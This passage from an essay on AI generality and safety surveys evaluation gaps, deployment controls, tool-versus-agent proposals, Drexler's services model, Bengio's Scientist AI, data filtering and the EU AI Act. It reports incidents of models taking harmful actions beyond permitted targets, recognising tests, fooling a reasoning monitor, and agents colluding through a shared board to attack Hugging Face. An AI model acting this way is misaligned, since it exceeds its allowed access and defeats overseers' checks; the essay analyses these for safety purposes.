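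Statistics support part of this argument, since a failure rate measured in tests applies only to the distribution of uses the tests sampled. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Yet when the company recreated a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A behaviour can be very rare across all tests and still be common in one kind of situation. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so running its existing tests a hundred times more often might not have helped.

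A second difficulty is that a model's broad knowledge includes information about tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. It adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Anthropic's follow-up tests ran into this problem. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in the recreated scenarios about 30% of the time, always after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were right, the company couldn't be sure how they would act in a real environment. Anthropic calls designing representative tests an open research problem.

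Gebru and Torres's conclusion is still too sweeping. People license doctors without examining them on every possible patient, and companies sell operating systems without trying every program that might run on them. Evaluators can also test for particular dangers instead of particular tasks, as AISI did with hacking. A hospital that uses a general model only to summarise referral letters can define that use and test it thoroughly. Such tests support limited claims about a known danger or a stated use. They can't support the claim that a model is safe in general, which the term "general-purpose" encourages.

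Doctors are also an imperfect comparison. An examiner can infer a lot from a few cases because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar patterns, and a doctor who passes this year's examination will be much the same next year. Language models' abilities are more uneven, and developers replace the models every few months.

### Control through deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, don't think safety can come mainly from the model. In "AI safety is not a model property" (2024), they pointed out that a persuasive email may be marketing or fraud depending on who sends it and why, and that a model asked to write one usually lacks that information. Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what people allow it to affect. They argue that organisations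 can control capable systems much as they control other risky technology, by limiting access, monitoring behaviour, installing automatic cut-offs and requiring a system to perform well in minor roles before giving it a major one.

The incidents give this view considerable support. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also ran its newer safeguards on the old transcripts and found its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI has introduced monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Restricting access to Mythos-class models is also a deployment control. In October 2026 Anthropic divided its scheme for security professionals into three tiers, so people can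 use the same models with stronger or weaker restrictions depending on their work.

But the same record suggests that capability affects how well such controls work. OpenAI had put its agents in separate environments, and they found a way to communicate anyway. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. If three monitors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three when their failures are independent, but 1 in 10 does when the same false argument convinces them all. Such shared weaknesses are likely if the monitors are all language models with similar training.

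Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that companies should then use more varied safeguards and give agents less access, and in both cases the companies had left openings they could have closed. Limiting access is easiest when the job is narrow. A program that checks invoices only needs to read invoices and flag errors, so its owner can block everything else. An assistant meant to handle any task may need someone's email, files and bank account, and each permission its owner removes reduces what it can do.

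## 2012–2026: proposals to avoid or limit generality

An owner can remove an assistant's permissions one at a time, but several researchers have proposed limiting the system before anyone uses it. Different proposals leave out the ability to act, the system's own goals, part of its knowledge, or a wide range of tasks. Russell's proposal, a machine that is uncertain about its objective, leaves out none of these. The others all make the system somewhat less useful, and later training or a few added tools can undo some of their limits.

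### Tools that only advise

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

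Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from what follows, so he expected they could build an AGI as a tool too. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a machine asked to prevent human suffering. It might find that it could either kill everyone or cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If a tool listed both plans, a person could reject the first.

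This proposal limits autonomy but leaves the system's range and knowledge alone. Karnofsky answered three objections to it:

- **Gathering data is already a form of action.** He replied that a tool can work with the data it has and recommend collecting more.
- **A self-improving system would become an agent.** He thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.
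- **Someone would build an agent anyway to gain power.** He accepted that this might happen, but thought the answer was security against reckless developers, who would probably ignore any theory of how to make agents friendly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied a few weeks later that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. A complicated plan is too long to show in full, so the program needs a standard for choosing what to show the user. If the standard is how accurate the user's beliefs become, the program could show a shopkeeper a prediction that the shop will close within a month, which would come true if the shopkeeper gave up in despair. If the standard is how well things turn out, the program may do better by showing the user something false.

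He also doubted that people could check the answers. A chess computer may base a move on a tree of billions of positions, and nobody can read a DNA sequence and confirm that the resulting protein will cure cancer. He disagreed that most software gives advice, since a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

The value of human approval depends on the task. A chemist can test a proposed drug in a laboratory without understanding how the program found it, and can stop if the results are bad. Approval adds much less protection when the program proposes a long economic strategy that nobody can test in advance.

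### Why tools become agents

In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would win for two reasons: they are worth more to their users, and they learn better. People don't want good directions for their own sake, because what they want is to arrive. A person who has to approve every step also slows everything down. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

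1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If h is one half, a tool that works 10 times faster speeds up the whole process only 1.8 times, and no tool can speed it up more than 2 times.

Human approval can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. But chess has a fixed, undisputed objective. People deciding a hospital's budget also have to supply the objective, and a faster program can't replace that contribution.

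Gwern argues that a system learns more from data it chooses. Suppose an engineer wants to know which of 1,000 possible loads is the lowest that breaks a type of beam. Testing every load takes 1,000 beams, but a system that picks each load to halve the remaining range needs only 10. Gwern also counts choices inside a network, such as which part of an image to process in detail, as actions. He adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

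This part of the case is weaker. A tool could recommend each of the 10 tests, and the engineer could run them. Concentrating on one corner of an image is also very different from an action that could disable an off switch. The engineer becomes a serious bottleneck only at thousands of tests a day, which is the argument about speed again.

A system administrator described the same process from experience in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The administrator would write a program to answer a question and, once its answers were reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. The limit on autonomy is easy to remove, because connecting a tool's output to software that acts on it creates an agent. By 2026, developers routinely did this with language models.

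### Comprehensive AI Services

Karnofsky and his critics assumed that someone would build a single very general system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler questioned whether anyone would need one. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), many systems each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or checking a design. Their range grows until together they can do everything a general agent could.

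This resembles the "big switch" proposal of 1971, but Drexler added a service that develops new services, so the system would not be limited to problems that its existing programs covered. He suggested that matching requests to services could work roughly as follows:

1. The system represents every request and every service as a list of numbers, so that related ones have similar lists.
2. It multiplies the matching entries of a request and a service and adds the results to get a similarity score.
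3. The service with the highest score gets the request.
4. If no service scores high enough, a development service adapts an existing one or trains a new one. If that fails, the request goes to broader research services, which are slower and more expensive.

For example, suppose each list has just two numbers, the first for language and the second for food, although real lists have tens to thousands. A request to translate a recipe might be (0.8, 0.6). It scores 0.8 with a translation service at (1, 0) and 0.6 with a menu planner at (0, 1), so it goes to the translation service. A request to identify a bird by its song would score low with both, and a development service would have to train a new service on recordings.

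CAIS limits each service's task but not necessarily its knowledge. A translation service may benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job ends when the text is finished. Drexler applied the same reasoning to curing cancer, which he would divide among systems that model cells, plan experiments and compare proposals, with doctors, regulators and research managers overseeing the work as they do now. Other researchers had imagined giving the task to a single agent, which might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. With the work divided as Drexler proposed, nobody would have to write the complete definition of human welfare that the standard model seems to require.

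He also expected people to keep control of strategy. Missile defence may require decisions faster than people can make them, but long-term planning usually doesn't, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people a list of excellent options. He concluded that general agents offered "no compelling value", since services could do the same work with less risk.

Drexler thought that services could still be dangerous by helping malicious people, producing addictive products, or building the agents he wanted to avoid. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. The limit therefore lasts only as long as nobody asks the development service to build a general agent, or someone prevents it from doing so.

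### What developers built

A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, and the field moved towards single models that did many jobs. Drexler reviewed his predictions in 2023 in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. The table compares several of those predictions with what developers had built by 2026.

| Expectation in 2019 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Specialised systems would provide specialised services | Mostly wrong. One model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions |
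| A system could have broad knowledge and still do a bounded job | Right for most everyday uses, such as translating a letter |
| AI would speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself | Largely right. Developers use models to produce training data and feedback for other models |
| A general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services | Weakened, by his own account, because a single model turned out to hold many abilities |
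| General agents would offer no compelling value | Wrong as a guide to what companies would build |

In 2019 Drexler thought it would be surprising if a single network design were best for choosing Go moves, recognising faces and translating French. A single design may still not perform best at every task, since AlphaFold remains a specialist. But companies found it cheaper to adapt one general model than to build a separate network for each service. Drexler later concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He still knew of no persuasive argument for building a powerful single agent rather than an equally capable group of task-focused ones, though he now expected developers to build powerful single agents.

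Some products of 2026 superficially resemble CAIS. A coding assistant may divide a job among sub-agents, each with its own instructions and tools, and then combine their results. However, the sub-agents are often copies of the same general model, so one instructed only to review code still has the skills to exploit the flaws it finds. Its prompt and permissions are what make it narrow, and its owner can change them quickly.

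Dividing the work also doesn't guarantee independent checks. Drexler had argued that people could prevent collusion by giving systems different knowledge and roles and by using critics that kept no memory of earlier exchanges. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under nearly the opposite conditions, with similar tasks and a message board that gave them a shared memory. The attack shows that running many separate agents isn't enough to create the conditions Drexler described, though it doesn't refute his argument.

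### Narrow research and general methods

A company or government could go further than Drexler and support only narrow products. Russell gave a reason to doubt that this would keep the underlying methods narrow. When researchers take on a problem that existing methods can't solve, and try to have the machine work out the solution instead of programming it in, they often end up with a method that works on other problems too.

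His examples were digit recognition and AlphaGo. The learning algorithm LeCun used for digits also worked on other kinds of images, and AlphaGo's methods led to AlphaZero and MuZero.

Whether methods developed for a narrow problem are useful elsewhere depends on how researchers solve it. DENDRAL's chemical rules and much of the engineering in early chess programs were of little use for other problems. Most researchers now prefer machine learning to handwritten rules, so Russell's point applies to more narrow projects now than it would have in 1975. Restricting products to narrow tasks may still prevent harm, since a program that only reads digits can't make plans. But many of the methods needed for a general system will already exist if someone later wants to build one.

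### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system with very broad knowledge but no goals of its own in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data), summed over theories.

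Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge cable will last another ten years. In one theory, with a weight of 0.8, the cable is corroding slowly and has a 99% chance of lasting that long. In another, with a weight of 0.2, water has got inside and the chance is 40%. The system's answer is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.4, or about 87%. It isn't rewarded for reassuring the engineer, as a system trained to please them would be.

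Bengio and his co-authors want a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. Otherwise even a pure forecaster could learn to influence events. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody hears a forecast. If the forecaster announces a 99% chance, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. The average log loss is about 0.72 bits for an unheard forecast of 20%, but only 0.08 bits for the announced forecast of 99%. A system that learned from the results of its own published forecasts could therefore learn to cause panics. In 2012, a commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* had warned of such self-fulfilling predictions.

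As a second precaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking only counterfactual questions. The user would ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer, and the correct reply would be 20%.

The proposal has three main uses: helping scientists with research, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping people build smarter AI more safely. As a check on an agent, a Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes serious harm, and software would block any action whose probability is above a set limit. Even with good estimates, the check can block harmless actions. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions a day and the check blocks 1% of them, someone has to review 100 actions a day.

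A Scientist AI could not book a flight or repair a program by itself, so its users would give up much of what companies now sell. But they could restore these abilities quite easily with a short program that repeatedly queries the Scientist AI for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carries it out and observes the result. The combined system would be an agent even if the Scientist AI inside it still had no goals. Further training with rewards could also give the network itself goals.

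It is also uncertain whether a large network trained only to predict would be free of goals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting text. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* says language models have intelligence without goals but readily imitate systems that have them. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by having their system explain why people write what they write instead of continuing the text as those people would. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a system as capable as the leading language models.

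### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In the essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and he would allow systems to have some of these properties but not all three. The table applies his three terms to familiar systems.

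| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Chatbot without tools | Low | High | High |
| OpenAI's agents on ExploitGym | High | High | High |

Aguirre would enforce the separation partly through liability. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be legally responsible for any harm even if nobody could prove negligence, while weaker, narrower or more passive systems would face lighter rules. He also proposed capping computation at 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations per second to run one. A computer running at that speed would reach the training limit in about four months.

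This would preserve most scientific tools and many commercial ones. The main loss would be general agents. Companies were already selling these by 2026, so governments would have to withdraw existing products as well as prevent new ones.

The separation between the third and fourth rows of the table is also fragile, because a developer can move a chatbot from one to the other by giving it tools and letting it work unsupervised, which takes very little computing power. The limit on training would be harder to evade, because large computing centres are expensive and visible, but it would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained at the limit three years from now would be as capable as one that takes eight times the limit to train today.

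### Removing hazardous knowledge

Other researchers accept a general model but remove specific knowledge from it. This appeals to developers partly because models can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody intended. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested the approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering the training data before training to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons.

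Their filter first searched each document for terms on a list, such as technical vocabulary common in hazardous papers. Documents that contained enough of these terms then went to a small language model, which checked whether the text was actually hazardous. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on test questions about biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and his co-authors also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. Those safeguards usually train a model not to use knowledge it still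 contains, and a little further training can undo this, whereas an attacker who starts with a filtered model has to supply the knowledge itself.

A bigger weakness is that the filtered models could still use hazardous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search engine might. Filtering removed facts but left the models able to read and reason about new ones. It therefore protects best against someone who has the model but not the documents. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other defences.

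There are also two reasons the result may not apply to the leading models. First, a network with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a much larger network might work out some missing facts from related facts. Second, the method suits knowledge that appears in identifiable documents. A skill like Claude Mythos Preview's hacking would be much harder to filter out, because removing every text that teaches coding and reasoning would remove most of what makes the model useful. Even in biology, a filter strict enough to stop an attacker might make the model less helpful to a vaccine researcher.

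### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) attaches legal duties to generality but doesn't try to prevent it. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider sells it. The definition doesn't specify how much generality is significant or which tasks count, and the same gaps make definitions of AGI hard to apply.

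In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Engineers estimate the training computation of a language model by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens and by six. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold.

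Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training, but it doesn't measure the range of tasks a model can do. Gato could do hundreds of very different tasks, yet its training took only about 4 × 10^21 operations. The Commission therefore treats the test as an indication. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually general, and one above it can be exempt if it does only a narrow job, such as the guidelines' example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech.

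Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

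Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law directly reduces usefulness only slightly, since it doesn't limit what a general model may know or do. Its effect on safety depends largely on how well evaluators can test a system that has no fixed purpose.

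Under the guidelines, a company that further trains someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model the size of GPT-3, a third is about 10^23 operations. The fine-tuning on insecure code that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned would fall far below such a threshold. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without taking on a provider's duties.

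The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't mention autonomy, so adding tools doesn't change whether a model qualifies. But when the Commission decides whether a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, it can consider how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use.
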